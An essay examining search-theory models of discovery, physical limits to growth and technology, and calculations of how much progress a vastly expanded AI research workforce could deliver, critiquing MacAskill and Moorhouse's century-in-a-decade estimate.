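Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, consider a team looking for the one molecule, out of a million, that binds to a certain protein. If the team tests the molecules in random order, it can expect to need about 500,000 tests. If an AI model instead proposes molecules that each have a 1% chance of being the right one, the expected number of tests falls to about 100, which is one divided by the chance of success per test.

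In an earlier version, from 2024, the AI model ranks all candidates by their predicted chance of success. The team works down the list and stops when the next test would cost more than its expected gain. A better ranking puts the successes nearer the top.

Using AI to rank candidates helps a team find the successes sooner, but it does not add any to the list. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates work. A team testing at random has a hit rate of about 2% throughout. If a good ranking puts 15 of the 20 in the first hundred places, the hit rate is 15% for the first hundred tests and about 0.6% for the other 900. The rate drops because most of the successes have been moved to the start, but the team might conclude that AI had left fewer useful candidates to find overall.

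The value of good ranking also depends on the tail. If a model could discard 999 of every 1,000 candidates without losing the best, a team running a thousand tests would get the record that normally takes a million draws. That record would be 32 times higher than without the model for the Pareto tail, twice as high for the exponential tail and 0.1% higher for the uniform distribution.

Researchers make this gain only once. Afterwards, doubling the number of tests improves the record just as slowly as it would have after a million unaided draws. For the gains to continue, the ranking has to keep improving. In Jones's model it would have to improve enormously, because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes to sort through.

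Ranking also requires that similar candidates tend to behave similarly, as molecules do. Kortum and Jones leave this assumption out. Their draws are independent, so testing one candidate reveals nothing about the next, and no AI model could predict which candidates would work. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave for a scientific problem to suit AI: too many combinations to test them all, a clear objective, and enough data, real or simulated, to train a model. Designing a molecule meets these conditions much better than choosing a question that nobody has yet asked.

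Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will remain essential in such choices for about another decade, but their account of ranking applies equally to a laboratory without people. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes their 2018 model, in which AI could speed up discovery for a while, but any field would eventually accumulate more ideas than even a superintelligent system could search efficiently. Progress in that model slows but never stops.

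### Drawing from somewhere new

AI could therefore increase the number of draws or improve their order, and a thin tail or a ceiling would limit the benefit of both. AI could also open a new field with a different distribution. Suppose researchers have reached 0.999999 in the uniform example, where the maximum is 1, and then discover a field in which quality is uniform between 0 and 2. Their first draw there has an even chance of beating anything the old field could produce, whereas another million draws in the old field would improve their best result by at most 0.000001.

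The table shows how much each kind of help would matter in the different theories.

| Theory | More draws | Better ranking | A new field | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kortum's search, Pareto tail | Equal percentage gain from each doubling of total draws | Works like more draws | Helps if its candidates are better | Rising cost without end |
| Search with a thin tail and no recombination | Small gains | Works like more draws, so small gains | Can help greatly | Cost rising ever more steeply, without end |
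| Search with a ceiling | Almost no gain near the ceiling | Almost no gain near the ceiling | Raises the ceiling | Saturation, unless new fields keep opening |
| Weitzman's recombination | Faster growth | Faster growth | Adds to combinations already too numerous to test | Steady growth if the useful share holds |
| Jones's recombination | Little gain without more ingredients | Essential, to keep up with the recipes | Supplies new ingredients | Steady growth while sorting keeps up |
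| Ranked search of a fixed list | Finishes the list sooner | Finds the successes sooner | Supplies a new list | Saturation |

Only the two theories with a fixed limit, on quality or on the number of candidates, make saturation inevitable. Weitzman's model allows growth to halt but does not require it. In the remaining theories, there is always more to discover, though the search can come to require more resources than are available.

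The economists disagree about whether a new field counts as a new distribution. Kortum kept his distributions fixed for simplicity and suggested that later models could let research successes shift them. Jones prefers a single distribution covering every technology that could ever exist. He argues that people make discoveries in a certain order because some are ingredients of others, as telephones and semiconductors are of smartphones. On this view, a new field was always part of the same distribution, and the important question is whether that distribution has a ceiling. Search theory cannot answer that question because the answer depends on physics.

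Opening new fields also requires someone to choose to look for them. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model firms that choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas fails more often but pays more when it succeeds. AI makes distant combinations easier, which at first encourages firms to be more ambitious. But it also helps their rivals, so each success earns profits for a shorter time before something better replaces it. Under some conditions, once AI performs enough of the research, firms return to safer combinations of similar ideas. This result is theoretical and separate from the evidence on what scientists using AI study, but it suggests that competition could cause a shortage of bold discoveries even when plenty remain to be made.

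### Why history barely separates these theories

The Pareto and recombination models give the same steady growth for the whole economy, so growth statistics alone cannot show which is right. Patent counts might, because the models differ on how many new patents steady growth requires. In Kortum's model, each patented idea brings a percentage improvement, so a constant number a year is enough. In Jones's, new ideas are only slightly better than old ones, so the number has to grow exponentially.

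When Kortum was writing, the number of patents granted to US inventors each year seemed constant, at about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model, the rise in patents would have increased the rate of economic growth eightfold, which did not happen.

Changes in patent law since 1980 could explain part of the rise, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents alone. Their annual number increased more than 20-fold over a century, which supports his model, but it was roughly flat between 1950 and 1980. His model also implies that productivity differences between firms should gradually disappear, and he acknowledges that economists would need another explanation for why they persist. The patent evidence leans towards recombination, but data from a different thirty-year period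 could have pointed the other way.

Some economists do not think the fall in research productivity is a sign of fishing out. Klüppel and Knott estimated how strongly existing knowledge helps new research (described in Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*). Their estimates correspond to a β between about −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean that percentage gains get slightly easier as technology advances. They agree that overall research productivity has declined, but suspect this is because companies now manage research badly and leave too much of it to universities. If β were negative, growth should have accelerated as research effort multiplied, so bad management would have had to cancel out a very large gain. That seems less likely than some fishing out, though it remains statistically possible.

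A distant ceiling would be harder still to detect. If we remove every candidate with a quality above 10,000 from the Pareto tail with α equal to 2, the record after a million draws is about 995 instead of 1,000, a difference too small to show up in any real data on technology. After ten billion draws, it is about 9,950 instead of 100,000. The two records diverge noticeably only as the one with the ceiling approaches it. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, little more than one order of magnitude, and between 100,000 and a million draws, the two records never differ by more than about half a percent.

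## How much useful technology is left, and how hard would it be to develop?

Because a distant limit would hardly show in past growth, some people have tried to calculate one from physics. The best-known calculation concerns the whole economy and implies that growth at today's pace has to end.

### Atoms and doublings

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, supposed that world output kept doubling every 15 years, roughly its present pace. Ten thousand years would contain about 667 doublings, enough to multiply output by 10^200. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the mass within a million light years, so people could not reach much more than that in the time. With today's population rounded to 10^10, the sum is:

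10^10 people × 10^200 ÷ 10^70 atoms = 10^140 people per atom

Every atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Even a much shorter period leads to absurd results. The writer Magnus Vinding points out in *The future of growth* that after 3,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person.

Slower growth and space travel only postpone the problem. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, imagined turning the whole mass of the galaxy into people who each produced 10^100 dollars' worth of goods a year. Over 100,000 years, even that would be a return of only about 0.3% a year on everything humanity could invest today. Because nothing travels faster than light, the amount of matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any steady percentage rate.

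The argument, then, is hard to fault over ten thousand years, but it is much less informative about this century, because it limits how many times the economy can double and not how soon. Suppose people never leave the solar system, which has about 10^57 atoms, and, very generously, that each atom could support one person. The economy would then have about 156 doublings left. At 15 years each, they would take about 2,300 years, and fewer than seven would happen this century. But in a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson predicts from earlier accelerations that the economy could one day double every week or two. At 15 days each, all 156 doublings would take less than six and a half years.

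We also can't infer from an upper limit on output how many inventions are still to come. Growth could continue after technological maturity if a civilisation settled new planets, or stop when it had barely started inventing because it ran out of land. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reprinted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson writes that growth must end "soon" only on cosmological timescales.

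Some limits on particular technologies are closer. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10^51 operations a second, about 40 orders of magnitude more than computers could when he wrote. If performance doubled every two years, computers would reach that limit in about 250 years. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, people would need the entire output of the Sun in about 1,350 years.

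### Could useful ideas be as endless as art?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, doubted that atoms matter so much. He objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. People might be content with virtual goods, and a virtual world would not have to simulate every atom to be worth living in. In *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine that grants every wish, and asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

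Caplan extended the objection to art in another post on Econlib (2010). He asked whether people will also finish art if they will finish science because there is only so much to know. He suspected that "useful" might have more in common with "interesting" than with "true", and that people could keep inventing new applications of science forever, even after science was complete.

Hanson agreed that people would never run out of new stories, artworks or theorems, because there are far too many possible combinations. But he expected each new one to have close substitutes among billions of older ones, so it would add very little value for creatures like us. In search theory terms, people could keep drawing candidates forever, but human tastes, rather than physics, would limit the value of the best one. Hanson conceded that someone might create beings whose satisfaction could rise without limit,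 although he doubted that competition would favour them.

In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, considers how good life would have to become for the economy to keep growing 2% a year. In his example, the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of the world's output, and every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require life to become about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky says this doesn't prove that such growth is impossible, but he thinks it more likely that people would learn how to arrange matter well and then approach the limit quickly.

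In a discussion of his earlier essay *This Can't Go On*, one reader quoted an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. Even if a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states, so that some arrangement must be the best, nobody knows how good that arrangement is. Other readers tried basing the argument on information instead of atoms. Physics appears to limit the information a region can hold, and they estimated the galaxy's limit at about 4 × 10^106 bits. An economy that began with a single bit and grew by 2% a year would reach it in about 12,400 years. A bit has no fixed value, so this doesn't fully answer Ord, but it suggests that counting information instead of atoms postpones the limit by only a few thousand years.

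Caplan's objection is strongest against the idea that people will run out of things to make, since a composer can always write another song. It is much weaker for technologies whose performance engineers can measure, such as electric motors, which cannot turn more than 100% of their electricity into motion.

### How far present technologies are from their limits

Electric motors have little room left to become more efficient. In another essay, *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding puts their typical efficiency at around 90%, and large industrial motors now reach about 97%.

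Heat engines have a lower ceiling, which depends on the temperatures between which they work. With both measured from absolute zero, it is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

In the best gas-fired power stations, gas enters the turbine at about 1,600°C (1,873 K). With surroundings at 15°C (288 K), the maximum possible efficiency is 1 − 288/1,873, or about 85%. These stations reach about 64%.

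*The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, by the researcher Damon Binder, reports a laboratory record efficiency of 28% for solar cells with two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. An ideal two-layer cell would reach about 46%. Binder also reports that the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

Computing, by contrast, still uses far more energy than the physical minimum. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Nvidia's B200, a recent chip for AI data centres, draws about 1,000 watts and performs roughly 2.2 × 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each takes about 4.5 × 10^−13 joules. On the rough assumption that each calculation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. A computer that avoided erasing information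 could in principle use less than this minimum.

The limit on transport speed depends on the journey. For a flight from London to Sydney, low-orbit speed, about 28,000 km/h, is a more sensible limit than light speed, because a faster vehicle would fly off into space unless its engines held it down. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 690,000 km/h by falling towards the Sun.

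| Technology | Current value | Limit | Remaining factor | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of a large electric motor | about 97% | 100% | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Efficiency of a gas-fired power station | about 64% | about 85% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Efficiency of a two-layer perovskite cell | 28% | about 46% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Energy to make iron or aluminium | about twice the minimum | thermodynamic minimum | 2 | 1 |
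| Speed of passenger travel on Earth | 900 km/h | 28,000 km/h | 31 | 5 |
| Speed of the fastest spacecraft | 690,000 km/h | 1.08 billion km/h | 1,600 | 11 |
| Energy per 16-bit calculation | 4.5 × 10^−13 J | about 3 × 10^−18 J | 150,000 | 17 |

Vinding argues that many technologies are already so close to hard physical limits that they cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient, and that many can improve only marginally. This is one of his reasons for not expecting explosive growth. The first four rows support him, since each of those technologies could improve by at most about a factor of two.

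The last three rows fit Vinding's argument less well. He does expect trouble in computing, but for a different reason. He thinks silicon transistors are near the end of their development and that it is unclear whether anything will replace them. That is a claim about how hard the next step would be, since computing is still very far from its physical limit.

High efficiency also doesn't prevent people from building more of something. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. By Binder's figures, solar panels of ordinary efficiency covering all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, over 300 times as much. They would need more than three times the copper in all known deposits, so the obstacles would be materials and land rather than the efficiency of the cells.

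### Better versions and new kinds of device

A limit often applies to one design and not to the service it provides, as with lamps and the price of light. An ideal single-layer solar cell converts about 34% of sunlight. A second layer tuned to a different part of the spectrum raises the limit to 46%, and unlimited layers would raise it to about 69% for ordinary sunlight. Concentrating the light raises the limit further, which is how the best cells exceed the 40% that Vinding mentions.

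Binder's design for solar power shows that a new kind of device could greatly improve a technology without converting sunlight more efficiently. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, largely because they contain enough material to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designed a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It would convert 22–25% of sunlight, much like a good panel today, but would last only a year. Counting batteries and a 1,000 km transmission line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, some 35 times as fast as today's panels.

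The redesign is less impressive when measured by lifetime energy return. A panel that takes one year to generate the energy invested in it and lasts for 25 years produces 25 times that energy in total. Binder's system would take only ten days but last for only one year, so it would produce about 35 times the energy invested in it. That is a modest improvement for an owner who wants cheap electricity over a lifetime, but recovering the energy so quickly would be an enormous advantage for an economy trying to double as fast as possible.

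Vinding's near-ceiling argument works for particular machines, but it can't show that useful technology is nearly exhausted. Nor can we conclude that much is left, because nobody can list the devices that people have yet to think of. Physics might hide much more potential than we know, but in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding expects that people would eventually discover and exhaust that too, so the end would come later and at a higher level.

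Distance from a limit is also a poor guide to how hard the next improvement will be. Binder mentions titanium, which manufacturers still make by an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace that process has failed. It uses much more energy than the minimum required, but decades of effort have barely narrowed the gap.

### The difficulty of particular technologies

Denain and Ho (2026) complain that hardly anyone has tried to find out how hard it is to develop something that physics allows. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published in July in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, they observe that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI could become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies would be to build.

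Their main example is a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to invent technology radically faster than people could, and to build more capable successors. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they would probably have developed things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds objects by controlling individual molecules.

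Denain and Ho divide forecasts like this into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research. The second is that enough of these systems could then develop the most ambitious technologies within a couple of years. That would be true if a shortage of excellent workers were the main thing holding technology back, but they don't think anyone has established that it is.

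One proposed method for estimating how hard a technology would be to develop has three steps. First, a researcher would precisely define a technology, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward. Next, the researcher would assume a number of AI workers with given abilities, speeds and access to machinery. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long those workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

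Denain and Ho argue that estimating what weaker AI systems could do can set a useful minimum for what a superintelligent system could do, even if its specific actions are as hard to predict as a grandmaster's moves are for a chess beginner. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion better ones surely could too. If the expert-level systems could not, the debate could turn to which additional abilities would be needed.

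Economic growth is a poor guide to how much useful technology is left or how hard it would be to develop. A hundredfold increase in output wouldn't show whether people could upload their brains or travel to other stars. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated US economy could double its physical output about once a year with 2017 production methods. It could do this without any research, by building more factories and more robots to work in them.

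### Exploratory engineering

The closest existing work to what Denain and Ho want is exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to design something that nobody can build yet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the classic case. In 1903, he argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got there. His equation relates a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel:

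final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel)

Escaping the Earth's gravity requires a speed of about 11.2 km/s. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so if we ignore air resistance and the time spent fighting gravity, the rocket must weigh about 12 times as much at launch as it does once its fuel is spent. Gunpowder gives roughly 1 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much at launch, which is hopeless. Engineers could therefore tell from the rocket equation that they needed to change the fuel rather than keep refining gunpowder.

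It didn't show them how to pump, burn and control the new fuel, or how long it would take to learn. Denain and Ho acknowledge that the method is better at showing that there is a plausible way to build something, given enough resources, than at predicting when anyone will.

Denain and Ho's most ambitious example is *Eternity in six hours*, in which the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg argued that travel between galaxies would be relatively easy for a civilisation that had already spread among the stars, and that humanity itself could probably start such a project. As Denain and Ho describe it, Armstrong and Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart and worked through the physics. They concluded that people could begin to colonise the entire reachable universe within decades. If the calculation is right, there would be enough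 energy and raw materials. But nobody knows how to make a machine that can copy itself from whatever it finds in another star system, and we can't work out from an energy budget how much research that would take.

Binder's solar power system is the only public example Denain and Ho could find that combines this method with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder started from the time a panel takes to produce the energy needed to make its replacement, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days. He then asked how little material each part could contain and how much energy each kilogram would need.

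The light-absorbing layers would each be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and most of the film's weight would be in the plastic that protects them. For storage at night, Binder chose batteries that use iron ore and air, because the ore is almost free. He then accounted for the energy needed to build the mines, smelters and factories, and for the delays while materials moved through them. With storage and a 1,000 km line, the system could double in about 16 days. Long transport delays would slow it further, but across his designs the doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

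Some parts of the design are unproven. One battery catalyst would have to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours. Binder also says that complex products such as robots and computer chips might limit growth more than energy does, and that he finds them harder to analyse from basic physics.

Binder's figure of 16 days assumes that "decades of engineering advances" have already happened. It describes how fast the system could multiply once developed, and excludes the time an AI workforce would take to develop it, which is what Denain and Ho most want to know. Their best example therefore answers only part of their question, but it usefully rules out energy as the reason growth must be slow.

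### Judging the method by its successes

Rockets are a favorable example, and so is Denain and Ho's other example, Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio and television around the world through three satellites above the equator. Clarke was about 19 years ahead. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these cases to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. They add that futurists' predictions in general don't have such a bad record.

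Two successes would be impressive out of three attempts but not out of two hundred, and Armstrong and Sandberg don't say how many attempts there were. Failures would also be hard to count, because a design that hasn't been built yet may still be built later. Nobody has built the self-replicating probe they borrowed from the 1980s, but there were also no rockets in space forty years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and the first ones got there later.

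This bias matters less when exploratory engineering rules something out, as it did with gunpowder, because the conclusion depends only on the physics and the assumptions. But a designer who shows that something is possible may have missed a problem that appears only when people try to build it. Most forgotten failures would be of this kind, so the remembered successes probably make paper designs look more reliable than they are.

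### Nanotechnology in a year or two?

Accelerating one tonne of Cotra's spacecraft to 90% of the speed of light would take about 1.2 × 10^20 joules, even without losses. The world uses that much energy in about 75 days, so supplying it would be hard but not impossible for an economy that had multiplied several times. Chemical rockets could not do it, because the launch weight would have to exceed the final weight by a factor with more than 40,000 digits. Cotra's forecast therefore requires AI systems to invent and build a completely different form of propulsion.

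Living cells already show that molecular machines can copy themselves. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. But algae can't generate electricity or hold large, stable structures together, so they are not a working model of an industrial economy. If nanotechnology needed batteries and power lines, Binder expects it would face the same physical limits on them as his plastic film and would double in weeks. If it could do everything locally, he can't rule out doubling in several days.

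The research group Forethought reaches a similar range in *The Industrial Explosion*. It expects tiny robots that could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, based partly on analogy with biology and partly on experience curves, which track how costs fall as total production grows. Denain and Ho consider such biological analogies weak evidence on their own. Like Binder's estimate, Forethought's is about how fast the machines would multiply, so even if it is correct, it doesn't support Cotra's date for inventing them.

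A rough calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. The world has about ten million researchers. Suppose a billion AI systems, each equal to one researcher, worked on nanotechnology for two years. If λ were 1, meaning they never got in one another's way, they would do as much as today's researchers could in 200 years. If λ were 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large would make discoveries only ten times as fast, so they would do only 20 years' worth. Systems that kept improving, as Cotra expects, would do better, while slow experiments could limit progress however many systems there were. Nobody has shown whether nanotechnology would take today's researchers 20, 200 or 2,000 years.

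## How much progress would a vast increase in research effort buy?

Nobody knows how much research nanotechnology would take, but we can estimate how much overall progress a large research workforce would make if the past relationship between effort and progress held. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They mean the progress that another hundred years of ordinary research would bring if the number of researchers kept growing as it has in the past.

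They start from the fact that AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort. They expect it to reach parity, the point where AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together, and then to keep growing quickly for at least ten years. Their two scenarios for those ten years multiply together a few annual growth rates:

| Annual growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
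|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI systems | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing. In the aggressive scenario, training runs can still grow, and better AI also speeds up AI research.

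### Do the growth rates hold up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's March 2025 estimates for computing power have held up well. They estimated that the computing power used in training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5-fold. They assumed that the computing power available for running AI systems was growing 2.5-fold a year. The AI chips sold each quarter are still adding computing power at that growth rate, and Epoch AI estimates that the total available has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year.

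The estimate for efficiency is less reliable. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, largely from prices, that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite price falls of between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, and Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. But prices also fall because companies compete and chips get cheaper, and the growth in computing power already includes the effect of cheaper chips.

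One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnotes suggests that AI research effort would grow more slowly than the 25-fold a year they give for current trends. They calculate there that doubling the efficiency of running a model takes a fourfold improvement in training. The tenfold annual improvement in training would therefore raise running efficiency only about 3.2-fold. Multiplying that by 2.5 for growth in computing power gives about eightfold growth in research effort a year, which is still faster than their conservative scenario.

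Keeping this up for a decade would be expensive. The conservative scenario requires a thousandfold increase in computing power for running AI. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, or about 54 times as much after ten years. Annual spending on chips would therefore have to rise roughly 19-fold to reach a thousandfold increase. If spending stayed flat, AI research effort would grow about 500,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold.

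MacAskill and Moorhouse use a growth rate of 4% a year for human research effort, rounded down from the 4.3% that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States between 1930 and 2015.

Parity is much harder to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely within two decades and possible well within one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They also estimate that once AI systems match expert AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers worldwide.

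So large numbers of AI researchers could follow very soon after AI becomes able to do research. But AI research is unusually easy to automate, since it happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. Even in this field, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Anthropic's 26% is good evidence that AI is approaching parity with human researchers in AI research, but much weaker evidence about chemistry.

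### Fitting a century into ten years

The idea production function gives the rate of progress at each moment. To find the progress over a whole decade, we have to integrate it, which gives:

A(end)^β − A(start)^β = βθ · ∫ L^λ dt

The integral on the right is cumulative research effort, adjusted for crowding. If two periods start at the same level of technology and have the same value of this integral, they end at the same level, even if one lasts ten years and the other a hundred.

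Suppose there is no crowding, so λ is 1, and that research effort has been growing by 3.5% a year, slightly slower than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. If we measure effort in years of work by today's researchers, another century of ordinary growth would supply:

(e^3.5 − 1) ÷ 0.035 ≈ 918 years of today's effort

To make a century of progress in a decade, researchers have to do those 918 years of work in ten. If effort starts at today's level and grows at a steady rate m, then:

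(e^(10m) − 1) ÷ m = 918

The solution is m ≈ 0.64, so effort nearly doubles every year and grows about 590-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it must grow 600-fold or more.

Their conservative scenario goes far beyond that. A smooth ten-million-fold rise over the decade would supply about 6.2 million years of today's effort. Ordinary research, with its own growing workforce, would take about 350 years to match that total. Even the 500,000-fold rise that requires no extra spending on chips would produce about 270 years of progress.

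The close match with their 600 is partly luck, since they used different values: λ of 0.75, β of 2.4 and past growth of 4%. They also assumed that research effort jumps about 21-fold at the start, which immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and then grows by 40% a year. Together, the jump and the later growth raise research effort 620-fold.

They compounded the 40% growth once a year, which gives a 29-fold rise over the decade. Compounding continuously, as in the formula, gives a 55-fold rise and brings the total, including the initial jump, to about 1,200-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to rise about 2,700-fold, because so much of the work then falls in the last few years. They acknowledge that smooth growth would require a larger rise, but they estimate it at about 100% a year, or roughly a thousandfold over the decade. With the same values, a ten-million-fold rise brings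 about 280 years of progress, compared with their "over three hundred". These corrections hardly affect their conclusion, since 2,700 is still far below ten million.

### Why β cancels out

The calculation of the 918 years does not use β, the strength of the fishing-out effect, because a year of progress at the past rate already includes rising difficulty. Each gain also took more work over the last century, and progress continued because the number of researchers kept growing.

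β determines how much a century of progress raises productivity. If research effort grows by 3.5% a year and β is 3.1, the value Bloom and colleagues published for the US economy, a century of progress roughly triples productivity. If β were 0.2, it would multiply productivity about 40 million times. In both cases, fitting that century of progress into a decade takes a 590-fold rise in effort.

So the decline in research productivity, however steep, isn't a good objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse. A better objection is that the past rate of progress was never quite steady. US productivity growth has slowed since the 1930s, so how much progress "a century at the past rate" represents depends somewhat on which period one chooses.

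### How much crowding matters

Unlike β, λ does not cancel out. The number of human researchers grew gradually over decades, while the AI workforce would be enormous all at once and would lose far more effort to duplicated work. The table shows how the answer changes with λ.

| λ | Past growth of research effort | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress from a 10 million-fold rise | Progress from a 100 trillion-fold rise |
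|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 590-fold | 350 years | 790 years |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 1,800-fold | 310 years | 750 years |
| 0.75 | 4% | 2,700-fold | 280 years | 660 years |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 18,000-fold | 240 years | 660 years |

Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the effort needed about 30-fold. But it reduces progress in the conservative scenario by only about a third, because effort in that scenario far exceeds what is needed. With past growth at 3.5%, λ would have to be as low as about 0.26 before a ten-million-fold rise in effort produced less than a century of progress.

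Economists have little evidence on λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse take 0.75 from Bloom and colleagues and cite work by Jones and Williams suggesting that it is above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers occurs because the most able people become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability in this way, which would bring λ closer to 1.

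Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of a model share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse.

### Extrapolating far beyond the data

All these figures assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes, which nobody has been able to observe even at a thousand times today's workforce. The conservative scenario applies a pattern from a period when US research effort rose 23-fold to a ten-million-fold rise.

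A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits Trammell with the idea, replaces L^λ with the logarithm of research effort, scaled so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as it would with λ at 0.75. The two formulas would be hard to tell apart in historical data. But if effort rises ten-million-fold, and we ignore fishing out, progress becomes about 180,000 times as fast under the original formula but only 13 times as fast under the logarithmic one.

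MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under the logarithmic formula the case "no longer seems clear", especially with fishing out added back in. With that change, their other values and a smooth rise in effort, the formula gives about 38 years of progress in the decade instead of 280. The aggressive scenario gives only about 53 years, even though it ends with ten million times as much effort. Either result would be remarkable for a decade, but both fall well short of a century's worth of progress.

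Trammell has since argued that adding researchers could not plausibly keep speeding up progress without limit. At any moment, there is some amount of research effort beyond which more is useless. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

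If that limit were ten times today's research effort, and λ were 1 below it, a decade of research at the limit would produce about 43 years of progress. If the limit were a hundred times today's effort, a decade would produce about a hundred years of progress, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would be right even though nearly all of their ten-million-fold increase would be wasted.

The limit can also rise. Better simulators let engineers test more ideas at once, and software for coordinating AI agents lets more of them work usefully on one project. Trammell expects a large one-off jump when AI systems take over from people, partly because copies can share their results instantly. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much faster they solve it. Until someone does this, there will be very little evidence for the upper end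 of the forecasts.

### Can AI replace every researcher?

The calculation also treats AI work as a full substitute for human work. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are elsewhere.

The strictest assumption is that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions and people must do whatever AI cannot. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast. Making a century of progress in a decade requires an average of about 92 times today's research effort, even with λ at 1. With a constant human workforce, people could therefore be needed for at most about 1% of the work. If AI did only Anthropic's 26% of the work, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast.

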